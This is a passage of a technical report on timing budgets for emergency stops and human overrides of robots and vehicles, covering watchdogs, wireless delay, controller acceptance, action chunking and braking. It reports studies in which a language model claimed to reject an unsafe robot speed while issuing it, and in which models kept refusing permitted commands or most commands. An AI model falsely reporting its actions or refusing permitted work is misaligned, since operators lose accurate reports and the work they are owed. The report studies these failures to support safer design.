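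The safety function response time is the longest a safety signal can take to pass from the input device, through the network and safety controller, to the output device. For PROFIsafe, it is

response time = sum of all worst-case delays + largest extra delay from one watchdog

The extra delay for each part is its watchdog time minus its worst-case delay. It matters if a part fails just as someone presses the button, because the stop then comes only when the watchdog runs out. The formula includes only one such failure, on the assumption that two at the same moment are too unlikely to count.

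Suppose the warehouse's stop button uses two radio links, one to a central safety controller and one from there to the robot:

| Part | Worst-case delay (ms) | Watchdog (ms) | Extra delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button module | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Radio link to the safety controller | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Safety controller | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Radio link to the robot | 60 | 78 | 18 |
| Robot's output module | 10 | 12 | 2 |

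The worst-case delays add up to 140 milliseconds and the largest extra delay is 18, so the response time is 158 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 m/s covers 32 centimetres before it starts to brake.

ABB's *Safety function response time*, part of the manual for a safety controller, works through real configurations. One has a response time of 58.5 milliseconds with its modules connected directly and 73.5 over a PROFINET network. The 15-millisecond difference comes from two watchdogs, which ABB sets to 20 milliseconds each for the direct connection and 30 each for PROFINET. ABB uses half of each watchdog time as the worst-case transmission delay and the other half as the extra delay a failure could add. Counting only one failure, lengthening both watchdogs by 10 milliseconds adds 5 milliseconds for each of the two transmissions and 5 for the failure.

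ABB recommends setting these watchdogs about 30 percent above the longest response seen in testing. The PROFIsafe specification also recommends no more than 30 percent above the sum of the expected delays, according to PS-cE (2024) in *Why Should the Watchdog Time (F_WD_Time) Not Be More Than 130%* on a PROFINET forum. The response-time formula assumes that limit and would have to change for a longer watchdog time.

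An override budget has to use the link's guaranteed maximum delay, even if the link is usually much faster. Ding and colleagues measured delays of 30 to 39 milliseconds on a humanoid robot's wireless link, but their budget allows up to 192.

### Short watchdogs and needless stops

A shorter watchdog stops the machine sooner after a real failure, but it also stops the machine when a message is merely late. Schneider Electric's *Safety Response Time for SLCv2* makes the trade explicit with a setting for the number of lost messages the system tolerates. For a system with the same timing in both directions,

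response time = 2 × processing time + 2 × transmission time × (tolerated losses + 1)

Suppose processing takes 10 milliseconds at each end, and the system allows 20 milliseconds for each transmission. Each of the two links carries a message every 20 milliseconds and loses one message in 1,000 at random.

| Tolerated losses in a row | Response time (ms) | Average time between needless stops |
|---|---|---|
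| 0 | 60 | 10 seconds |
| 1 | 100 | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 140 | 116 days |

Tolerating two lost messages adds 80 milliseconds of delay, but it prevents enough needless stops to make an otherwise unusable machine practical. Real losses tend to come in clusters, however. A forklift parked in front of an antenna can block dozens of messages in a row, so needless stops will be more frequent than the table shows.

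As with large detection zones, needless stops can tempt workers to tamper with the safeguard. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International permits wireless links only if they are reliable enough to avoid such stops.

### What wireless tests have measured

A network's average delay is a poor guide to how long its watchdog must be. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, sent safety messages over Ethernet, Wi-Fi 6 and a private 5G network in an office with other Wi-Fi traffic. They recorded 10,000 cycles for each combination of network and security setting. These are the results with full encryption, along with the watchdog that ABB's 30 percent rule would give:

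| Network | Average delay (ms) | Longest delay (ms) | Watchdog (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | 4.1 | 9.8 | 13 |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.5 | 76.8 | 100 |
| Private 5G | 30.9 | 59.4 | 77 |

Wi-Fi was more than five times as fast as 5G on average, but it needs a longer watchdog timeout because a few of its messages were very slow. Encryption added less than 4 milliseconds even on 5G. The safety protocol added about 12 milliseconds on 5G because it requires a request and a reply.

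A test of 10,000 cycles would probably miss a delay that occurs once in 100,000 cycles. If the machine completed a cycle every 50 milliseconds, that delay would occur about every 83 minutes and would stop the machine each time it exceeded the watchdog timeout. A team choosing a timeout should test the link for days, with the normal number of machines and people moving around.

In an earlier test, reported in *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time*, Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues (2024) timed the whole route from a wireless emergency stop to a controller and back to a robot or signal light. Across 14,580 valid measurements over private 5G and a short-range factory radio, the average was 66.8 milliseconds and the longest was 113.5. Adding the longest delay from each segment gave a higher total, 149.6 milliseconds, because those delays never coincided during the test. The researchers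 used this sum to calculate a safety distance of 0.3 metres for a hand moving at 2 m/s. The links did not yet use a safety protocol, so a PROFIsafe calculation would have to add the delay from a watchdog.

**The Athena rescue robot.** Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, built a remote emergency stop for less than €90. The handset sends its state about 20 times a second over Bluetooth and a second short-range radio link, and about 9 times a second over LoRa, a slower long-range radio. The robot cuts power to its motors if it receives nothing on any link for 300 milliseconds. The researchers switched the stop 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

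| Condition | Average delay (ms) | Longest delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight, 12 m | 8 | 29 |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 | 113 |
| Through a glass door, 12 m | 8 | 62 |
| Through a building wall, 12 m | 33 | 128 |
| LoRa only, clear line of sight, 12 m | 249 | 268 |

These times run from the handset's command to release the stop until power returned. The researchers timed the release because voltage lingering in the measuring circuit would have distorted the time to cut power, and because the 300-millisecond watchdog could have cut power before the stop command did. They argue that a stop message takes as long to transmit as a release message. That is reasonable for the radio link, but the test doesn't show how quickly the motors lose power.

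An override budget should allow at least 300 milliseconds, because if the link fails just as the operator presses the button, the robot keeps going until the watchdog times out. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, it would travel 45 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. On the faster links, the robot can miss about five messages in a row without stopping, but if only LoRa were working, two missed in a row would stop it.

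### Remote driving

With a remote driver, the picture from the vehicle is already old when it appears on the screen, and the driver's command takes time to travel back. In an override budget, the picture delay comes before operator awareness (t3) and the command delay comes after the operator's input (t4). A test that starts when the driver presses the brake does not measure the picture delay.

*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) describes a cheap way to measure the delay from camera to screen. A microcontroller switches on an LED in front of the vehicle's camera and records the time. A light sensor attached to the monitor detects when the LED appears on the screen. Most measurements fell between 150 and 160 milliseconds. Network delay over 5G was typically 18 to 20 milliseconds, so most of the delay came from capturing, compressing and displaying the video.

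Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues found a similar pattern with a real car in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025). The picture took 202 milliseconds on average to reach the driver, while a network round trip took 47 milliseconds. If the command takes half the round trip, the two delays total about 226 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 3.1 metres in that time, on top of the distance it covers while the driver reacts. A faster network would help little unless the cameras, video software and screens also improved.

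Jitter, the variation in delay, makes the picture freeze and then jump ahead. Software can smooth the picture by holding early frames until late ones arrive. If frames take between 150 and 250 milliseconds to arrive, delaying them all to 250 milliseconds removes the jumps, but the driver then always has the longest delay. A budget should use the delay after smoothing.

When the link fails, a watchdog can stop a factory robot, but braking a car in traffic the same way may cause a crash. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) argues that drivers behind a remotely driven car can't anticipate sudden braking caused by a lost connection. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h with another car one second behind it. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both cars can brake at 8 m/s². If the remotely driven car brakes fully, the second car hits it. If it brakes at 2 m/s², the second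 car can stop in time, but the first needs 48 metres of clear road instead of 12.

The right response therefore depends on the traffic and the road. German rules for remote driving require a "minimal risk manoeuvre", but according to *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, they don't specify what the manoeuvre must be able to do. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) proposes allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can reach safety by itself after losing the link. A car that can only brake in its lane might qualify for a quiet industrial estate but not for a motorway.

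### When the remote person only advises

Most robotaxi companies say their remote staff advise the vehicle and don't drive it. The vehicle should then stay safe even if no adviser responds, though it may hold up traffic. But if a remote worker must intervene to prevent a crash, that person is part of the override chain, and every stage needs a time limit.

In early 2026, seven companies, including the self-driving truck company Aurora, answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that a truck's safety should not be affected if a remote specialist fails to respond. The truck would perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

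Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its robotaxis' connection to remote staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds to staff abroad, and compares the connection to the blink of an eye. Those figures cover only transmission. Waymo's letter to a senator says that getting advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time a person needs to review the request and respond. At 30 mph, a car travels 40 metres in three seconds. The letter says the car handles collision avoidance itself, can reject advice, and looks for a safe place to pull over if it can't maintain a stable connection. About 70 remote staff are on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, so they couldn't watch every car continuously.

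Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the companies, using their letters and follow-up answers:

| Company | Typical one-way delay (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 to the vehicle | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 |
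| Aurora, Tesla | Not stated | Not stated |

A test should time each direction separately. Halving Motional's round trip would give 190 milliseconds each way, which understates the delay for the picture and overstates it for the command. A median is also unsuitable for a safety limit, because half of all messages take longer. The senator's office has announced plans for legislation that would set standards for this delay.

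Tesla is the clearest exception to the advice-only approach. The company says in its letter that remote staff may drive a robotaxi as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph, after checks on the connection and vehicle. The speed limit reduces the effect of delay, since in 300 milliseconds a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph but 6 metres at 45 mph. A remote driver at 10 mph still has to stop for a pedestrian, so this role needs a full timing budget.

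Remote advice can also create a hazard. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the mistake. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers in practice, and that the question is whether the vehicle and its remote staff are acceptably safe together. The school bus case supports the second point, but a faster connection might not have helped if the assistant had misjudged the scene.

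A company can test whether its vehicles need only advice by cutting the link on a closed track, both before a person answers and halfway through an instruction. If the vehicle reaches safety without help each time, the company can leave the remote delay out of the collision budget for those situations. It also has to test wrong and outdated advice over a working link, because a watchdog can't detect a mistaken instruction that arrives on time.

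## When the controller accepts the override

A stop command can reach the robot on time but have no effect for a while, because the controller must first check the command, hand over control and discard the movements it has already planned. Suppose that in another drill the command takes only 0.1 seconds to arrive over the radio link, but the robot keeps following its route for another 0.6 seconds.

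### Four events that logs often merge

| Event | Seconds after the button press | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The controller receives the command | 0.10 | The link works |
| It judges the command valid | 0.15 | The message is intact and comes from someone allowed to send it |
| It transfers authority | 0.20 | The software has switched from the planner to the override |
| It executes the last autonomous command | 0.70 | Only the override now drives the motors |

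At 2 m/s, the robot travels 1.2 metres between receiving the override command and executing its last autonomous command. A log entry called "override accepted" could refer to any of the four events, so one supplier could report 0.1 seconds and another 0.7 seconds for the same robot.

A test should set controller acceptance, t5, at the last event, when the override's first command replaces the last autonomous command at the motors. Until then, the robot is still carrying out its own plan. If there is a gap between the two commands, the motors usually keep driving toward their last target, so the gap counts as delay. The transfer of authority is easier to log, but in this drill it came half a second before the robot dropped its old route.

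An acknowledgement message doesn't prove that the controller has accepted the override. Software usually sends one after receiving or checking a command, before anything changes at the motors. If a language model writes the message, it can also be false. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested language models that direct a humanoid robot. In one trial, the operator ordered the robot forward at 50 percent speed while a person stood 0.6 metres away, a distance at which the rules allowed only 30 percent. GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected the order, but it had issued the movement at 50 percent.

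A log of the commands entering the motor drives, each labelled with its source, is better evidence. t5 is then the time of the first override command after the last autonomous command.

### What the controller waits for

Some of the delay comes from filtering the input. The metal contacts in a button bounce when they meet, so the signal flickers for a few milliseconds. Debouncing means waiting until the signal has been steady for a set time, perhaps 20 milliseconds. A stop circuit can avoid this wait by acting on the first change and debouncing only the reset.

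A car has to detect an override from the steering wheel or the pedals, and it ignores inputs below a threshold because small movements may be unintentional. Suppose a driver's torque on the wheel rises by 5 newton-metres per second. A threshold of 1 newton-metre delays the override by 0.2 seconds, and a threshold of 3 newton-metres delays it by 0.6 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car travels 12 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds. If the torque rises by 30 newton-metres per second instead, the higher threshold adds only 0.07 seconds. Thresholds therefore add the most delay when a driver is hesitant, and a test that uses only violent inputs will underestimate it.

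The controller may also check whether its current mode allows the override. Tesla, for example, lets remote staff take control only at 2 mph or less. Such a check can go wrong if the stored mode is out of date. In four of five sessions with its full conversation history, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands because of a disconnected camera after the camera had reconnected, refusing up to eight in a row.

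Arbitration is how the controller chooses between commands that arrive together. A stop command needs priority over movement commands, and it has to stay in force until someone deliberately releases it. If the controller simply obeyed the newest command, a planner that sends 50 commands a second would cancel a single stop command within 20 milliseconds. Steering is harder to arbitrate because neither of two conflicting directions is safer in every situation.

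The largest delay often comes from queued motion. In the drill above, the controller had already sent half a second of the route to the motors' buffer, and switching modes did not empty it.

### Real and accidental overrides

Filters and thresholds exist because some inputs are accidental. A sleeve can catch a button, and a knee can nudge a steering wheel. Let p be the probability that an input is deliberate, M the cost of ignoring a real override, and F the cost of obeying an accidental one. Obeying is the better choice when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which means

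p > F / (F + M)

If ignoring a real override is 100 times as bad as obeying an accidental one, the controller should obey whenever p is above about 1 percent. This ratio roughly fits a stop button in a warehouse, where a false stop wastes a minute of work. On a motorway, obeying an accidental nudge could leave a car with nobody steering, so F is much higher and a higher threshold makes sense. A clear warning whenever the assistance switches off would reduce F and allow a lower threshold.

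The consequences of accepting an override too late or by mistake also change from moment to moment. A controller could lower its threshold when a collision is close, but it would then rely on the same sensors that may have missed the hazard. A safer design responds in two steps. The machine starts to slow at the first sign of an override and resumes if the input disappears within, say, 0.2 seconds. This works for machines that can slow down without creating a new hazard.

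Controllers should be stricter about commands that start motion than about commands that stop it, because ignoring a start command does little harm, while obeying an accidental one may injure somebody. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) examines vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Given an empty instruction, six trained versions still completed a task in 2.5 to 94.0 percent of trials. Blocking all movement when the instruction is empty solves that case, but it doesn't block movement when the instruction is "do something" or the nonsense string "xxx". A stopped robot that resumes whenever its instruction field contains text could therefore restart because of a typing error.

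### ADAS-TO: overrides on real roads

Most takeover experiments start with a request from the car. In ordinary driver assistance, which drivers must supervise throughout, they often take over without one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a collection of 16,446 such takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The recordings come from openpilot, a driver-assistance system that controlled the car in about a third of the clips and, in the rest, only logged data while the factory system drove.

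Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after disengagement, when the logged status of the assistance switches from on to off. Many drivers had taken over to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. The researchers removed these planned manoeuvres, which left 6,206 manually reviewed takeovers during lane keeping or car following. The sorting involved some judgement, and 79.4 percent of the labels agreed in a blind check of 325 clips.

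Wang and Zhou found that the driver acted before the assistance disengaged in 65.6 percent of takeovers with braking or steering. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 2.4 metres. They counted steering as an action if the car detected the driver's input and the wheel turned faster than 2 degrees per second. They excluded the accelerator because pressing it temporarily overrides the assistance in some cars and disengages it in others.

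In the override chain, the driver's first input is t4, and disengagement is the event closest to the transfer of authority. A study that uses disengagement to mark the driver's response would record most of these drivers as slower than they were. The 0.08 seconds is not a clean measure of the controller's delay, because in the other 34.4 percent of cases braking or steering began at or after disengagement. In those cases, the driver may have pressed a cancel button or the system may have switched itself off.

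The danger often continued after the driver's input. Wang and Zhou compared the lowest time to collision (TTC) in the five seconds before disengagement with the lowest in the five seconds after it. They counted a conflict as resolved once TTC returned to its earlier level, or the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead, for at least one second.

| Takeovers | Number | Lower minimum TTC after disengagement (%) | Median time to resolution (s) | Resolved within 5 s (%) |
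|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with TTC data before and after | 3,827 | 62.5 | 0.92 | 81.9 |
| Closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement | 2,031 | 78.5 | 2.11 | 75.5 |
| Closing, with the same vehicle ahead for 5 s | 994 | 78.4 | 1.92 | 78.0 |

When drivers braked, the average TTC curve reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Because the curve averages many events, this figure isn't a reaction time, and the lowest TTC for individual drivers may have come much earlier or later.

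TTC can fall after takeover even when the driver brakes hard enough to avoid a collision. For a gap s and a closing speed c, TTC starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds c²/s. Avoiding a collision takes only half as much, c²/2s. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the two values are 0.83 and 0.42 m/s². A driver who brakes at a relative 0.6 m/s² will avoid the collision, but TTC will still fall from 6 to about 5.5 seconds over the first 2.8 seconds. Some of the 78.5 percent therefore reflects the geometry of closing on another vehicle rather than poor braking. The finding still shows that a timing budget can't treat disengagement as the end of the danger.

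Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that 323 involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40 percent of those cases, time to collision was below 2 seconds after the takeover. In 97 of them, the logged sensor data omitted the vehicle visible on video, showed it late or didn't match it.

The researchers also fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster, relative to the remaining gap, than the model predicted. This is consistent with people intervening when the car brakes later than they would. But the difference between the actual and predicted closing rates added little to predictions of when a takeover would happen.

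The logs do not record when the driver understood the danger or why the assistance disengaged. In a closer analysis of 308 disengagements, 12 had no recorded driver input, and in 54 the only recorded input came more than two seconds earlier. A gap as short as 0.08 seconds also depends on how each car timestamps and processes its signals. The logs also do not show how the factory systems made their decisions. A system may have held a driver's input until it met a steering threshold or passed a mode check, and the car's own commands may have continued after the status changed. Nobody can tell from these recordings what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

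### Robots that plan in blocks

Queued motion is a particular problem for robots controlled by VLA models. These models are too slow to compute every movement separately, so they usually produce a block of future actions, called an action chunk. The robot executes part of the chunk while the model computes the next one.

The settings in Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, make a useful example. A block contains 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, or one second of motion. Suppose the robot starts computing a new block every 25 actions, and each computation takes 120 milliseconds including the network. An operator tells the robot to stop by changing its written instruction, just after the model has read the old one:

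| Time (ms) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model reads the camera and the old instruction, and starts computing block B |
| 10 | The stop request arrives |
| 120 | Block B is ready and the robot starts executing it |
| 500 | The model reads the camera again, and now the stop request |
| 620 | Block C is ready, the first that takes the request into account |

The robot keeps executing old actions for 610 milliseconds after the request. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel about 30 centimetres in that time. If the request had arrived just before the model read its inputs, the delay would have been 120 milliseconds.

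According to *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot that computes while it moves takes at least one computation time to respond, and at most that time plus the interval between the starts of two consecutive computations. Since a request can come at any point in the cycle, every value in between is equally likely. The average here is 370 milliseconds, but a single trial could give a response time as short as one-fifth of the worst case.

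The delay depends heavily on hardware. Lu and colleagues measured a computation time of 80 milliseconds for the VLA model π0.5 on a fast graphics card and 303 milliseconds on a cheaper one. With the shortest workable interval between computations, the worst-case delays are 180 and 637 milliseconds. Their method finishes the first actions of a block early and sends them to the robot while the model refines the rest. This cuts the worst-case delay on the cheaper card to about 505 milliseconds.

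A robot can jerk when it switches from one block of actions to the next, because the new block may follow a different path. Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking to prevent this. The method freezes the actions that the robot will execute while the model is computing, then generates the rest of the block to continue smoothly from them. It does not shorten the delay, because the robot still executes the frozen actions first. In tests such as folding shirts and lighting a candle, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robot's work. Two simpler methods, which average overlapping blocks, made the arms shake enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

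That robustness helps with folding shirts, but it can hide a delay that matters for an override. With an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, the robot works just as well but responds to a stop request at least 200 milliseconds later. The frozen actions are unavoidable in this design. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) defines the problem so that if a computation takes d steps, the first d actions of the new block must come from the old one.

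Other methods are designed to respond sooner when something changes. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes computing new blocks more often after a significant change in the scene, and less often otherwise to keep the motion steady. *PACT-VLA* (2026) uses observations that arrive during the computation to choose which block to execute. Both could help when a person walks into view, but a supervisor pressing a stop button in another room doesn't change the robot's camera image.

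A stop command should bypass the model and go directly to the program that feeds actions to the motors. That program can delete the queue and issue a stop within one 20-millisecond step. In the example, block B is still being computed when the stop command arrives. If the program accepts block B at 120 milliseconds, the robot will start moving again. The program has to reject every block computed from observations made before the stop, and a test should include stop commands sent while a block is being computed.

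The queue can also hide a broken connection. In *When to Switch* (2026), the robot pauses only if it finishes its remaining actions before the next block arrives. With a one-second block, a robot could lose its connection to the model and keep moving for most of a second. A watchdog that only checks whether the motors are receiving commands would not detect this.

A better watchdog checks how old the information behind each action is. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, call this the action age, the time from an observation to the execution of an action based on it. In their simulation, the robot executes 20 actions a second and starts a new block of actions after every 10. Even with instant computation, its actions are up to 450 milliseconds old. With a computing delay of 400 milliseconds, they are 400 to 850 milliseconds old.

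They tested how much this matters in 4,000 simulated trials with π0.5. A trial counted as unsafe if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 centimetres or pressed with more than 150 newtons on something it shouldn't.

| Camera position | Unsafe trials, no delay (%) | Unsafe trials, 400 ms delay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Rotated by 60° | 21.5 | 58.5 |

The delay added 3.5 percentage points with the usual camera position and 37 with the rotated one. A team that sets its limit on action age in a tidy laboratory could therefore set it far too high for a robot with a camera that has been knocked out of position. The study tested one model and one kind of disturbance in simulation, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other robots.

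Another approach is to train the model itself not to carry out a prohibited task. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this can fail once the task is under way. Several retrained models never switched on a simulated stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but did so every time when they took over from the original model halfway through. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

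The researchers then trained a model to hold still at every point in the prohibited task. The new model dropped nothing and completed the task after 1.3 percent of takeovers, compared with 99.7 percent for the original model. The method suits only tasks where holding still is safe. The stove result means that override trials have to begin mid-movement, because a robot that obeys at rest may not obey once it has started moving.

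The model may retain its old plan even after a successful stop. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) notes that queued actions are not the only information that can carry over, since some models also store earlier camera frames. If someone moves an object during the stop, the robot may resume using frames that show the object in its old position.

### Language models in the stop path

In some robots, a language model sits above the movement controller, interpreting an operator's request and calling skills such as "walk forward" as software tools. *Tripwire* (2026) points out that the language model in this arrangement cannot intervene while a skill is running, even if the movement has become unsafe. The paper proposes having the language model write small monitoring programs that can interrupt the skill. These programs halved human contact in a comparison using the strongest movement controller,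 but they still depend on answers from a small vision-language model.

*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs two copies of a model on a humanoid. One controls the current task while the other listens. If someone says "stop", the listening copy outputs a halt marker, which interrupts the first copy and sends a halt command to the robot. The emergency stop worked in all 30 trials, but the paper does not report how long it took, so we can't tell whether it is quick enough. The robot's spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average, and a halt may be quicker because the marker comes first in the output.

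The Fraunhofer benchmark by Bajrami and colleagues reports delays. In it, a language model received an operator's commands and had to follow five safety rules. It had to stop the robot if the camera disconnected or a person came within 0.5 metres, and limit its speed to 30 percent if a person was within 1 metre. It also had to make the robot sit down when the battery fell below 15 percent, and keep it inside its workspace. The main tests used text and invented sensor readings, with no physical robot.

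The researchers ran 40 sessions of 100 commands each. In half of the sessions, the model received the full conversation history with every command. In the other half, it received only the last 20 messages and a summary of the rest. Each violation total below covers 500 commands.

| Model | Median delay, full history (s) | 95th percentile, full history (s) | Median delay, short history (s) | Violations, full history | Violations, short history |
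|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 | 13.0 | 3.7 | 19 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| qwen3:8b, run locally | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 156 | 51 |

Under these standard settings, the medians range from 1.3 to 5.9 seconds. The fastest model broke the most rules. An earlier Claude session, which did not reuse stored computation from previous commands, had a median of 48.3 seconds.

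The benchmark allows 500 milliseconds for the robot to stop after its camera disconnects. The cloud models' median times are 7 to 12 times that. Bajrami and colleagues describe even the fastest model as an order of magnitude too slow, but the local model's 1.3 seconds is only about two and a half times the limit. That would still be too slow for the warehouse aisle, where the controller must accept the command within 1.6 seconds of hazard onset and the earlier stages use most of that time.

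These delays run from the completion of one command to the completion of the next, so a model may have issued a stop before its turn ended. But they otherwise understate the problem, because the models did not check the sensors between commands. If the camera failed while the operator was silent, the model would not detect the failure until the operator spoke again, however quickly it could compute.

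A model can also get stuck calling functions. In an early session, the camera disconnected while a person was nearby, and Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, so the robot could not respond to anything else. The researchers then capped each turn at 20 function calls, but Gemini still reached the cap on 21 turns.

A model can avoid violations without being useful. A larger local model, qwen3:30b, broke no rules in a follow-up simulation but refused 62 percent of commands outright. Claude often refused to move when the rules allowed 30 percent speed.

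Much stronger models have come out since, and they may follow the rules more reliably. The delay is harder to remove, because a language model has to read its input and generate a response before the robot can act on it. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that deterministic monitors on the robot, simple programs that always give the same response to the same reading, should handle time-critical stops. The language model would handle decisions where a delay of a few seconds does no harm, such as how to hand over a tool without pointing the blade at someone.

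The monitor has to be able to override the language model and keep the robot stopped. If it only cancels the current movement, the language model may send the same command again a few seconds later.

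## From accepted command to stopped motion

When the controller drops its old plan at t5, the machine is still moving at full speed. The actuator response stage runs from t5 until the wheels or joints stop at t6. The 0.5 seconds used so far for the warehouse robot's response assumes that its brakes reach full force the instant the controller accepts the command, but real brakes and motors take longer.

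### Dead time, build-up and deceleration

A stop begins with dead time, in which the machine doesn't slow down. A relay has to open, or the electronics that drive the motor have to change their output. Many robots have a brake that an electromagnet holds open against a spring. After the current stops, the magnetic field takes tens of milliseconds to fade. In a hydraulic brake, the pads first have to cross a small gap to the disc.

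In the next phase, build-up, the brake pressure or motor torque rises to its limit. Designers often slow this rise because a jolt can throw off a load. The machine then slows at its full deceleration until it stops.

Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 m/s, with a dead time of 0.1 seconds, a steady build-up over 0.2 seconds and a full deceleration of 4 m/s²:

| Phase | Duration (s) | Speed at the end (m/s) | Distance (m) |
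|---|---|---|---|
| Dead time | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Build-up | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| Full deceleration | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.7 | | 0.89 |

The robot covers almost two-thirds of the distance before its brakes reach full force. In the aisle, it has to begin stopping 0.2 seconds earlier and takes 0.2 seconds longer to stop, so the deadline stays at 2.4 seconds. The time required rises by 0.2 seconds, so drill A's margin worsens from −0.4 to −0.6 seconds.

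For a speed v and a full deceleration a, the totals are

stopping time = dead time + build-up time / 2 + v/a

stopping distance ≈ v × (dead time + build-up time / 2) + v²/2a

Only half the build-up time counts as delay, because the brakes work at half strength on average during build-up. The formula slightly overestimates the distance, here by 7 millimetres.

Many safety calculations leave out the time deceleration takes to build up. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), for example, assumes that an approaching robot holds its speed during the reaction time and then slows uniformly. That model still works if the engineer adds half the build-up time to the reaction time.

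A machine needs more distance to stop if it is speeding up when the command arrives. ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for the IRB 1090 arm warns that an accelerating axis keeps accelerating during the delay. If a tool is moving at 1 m/s and accelerating at 5 m/s², a dead time of 0.1 seconds lets it reach 1.5 m/s. Its braking distance is then 2.25 times as long as it would be from 1 m/s. A test that only stops the arm at a steady speed would miss this.

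### How the distance grows with speed

The delay adds a distance proportional to speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed. For the warehouse robot, the dead time and half the build-up time add up to 0.2 seconds:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance from delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.80 |

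At 1.6 m/s, the distance travelled during the delay before braking equals the braking distance. Below that speed, the delay adds more distance than the braking, so a brake that engages sooner may help more than a stronger one.

Including the earlier stages changes the balance between the distance travelled before braking and the braking distance. In drill A, the controller accepted the command 2.0 seconds after hazard onset. With a total delay of 2.2 seconds, the two distances would be equal only at 17.6 m/s, or about 63 km/h. Warehouse robots move much more slowly than that, so the time before acceptance matters far more than their brakes.

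Passenger car rules use the same two terms. In its basic test, UN Regulation 13-H, on car brakes, sets a maximum stopping distance of 0.1v + 0.006v² metres, where v is the speed in km/h. The distance starts when the driver begins to press the pedal. At 100 km/h, this allows 10 metres for delay and 60 for braking. The first term corresponds to 0.36 seconds at the initial speed, and the second to a deceleration of about 6.4 m/s².

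A measured deceleration doesn't include the delay before it begins. Police tests after the Tempe crash measured an average deceleration of 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 21.4 metres from 44 mph. If the brakes also had the 0.36-second delay that the regulation allows, the car would need another 7 metres. A brake test for an automated vehicle therefore has to start at the electronic command and record the whole deceleration curve.

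### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for robot arms:

| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and brakes or friction stop the machine | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control | Off once the machine has stopped |
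| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control | On |

A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment, because neither the software nor the motors have to work, but it may not be the fastest. If the warehouse robot had no spring-applied brake, it would coast for 10 metres after its power was cut, assuming rolling resistance slowed it by 0.2 m/s².

On arms with strong brakes, category 0 can be the shorter stop. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 760, which stacks loads of up to 450 kilograms, gives results for each of its three main axes at maximum speed, load and reach:

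| Axis | Category 0 | Category 1 | Mains power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
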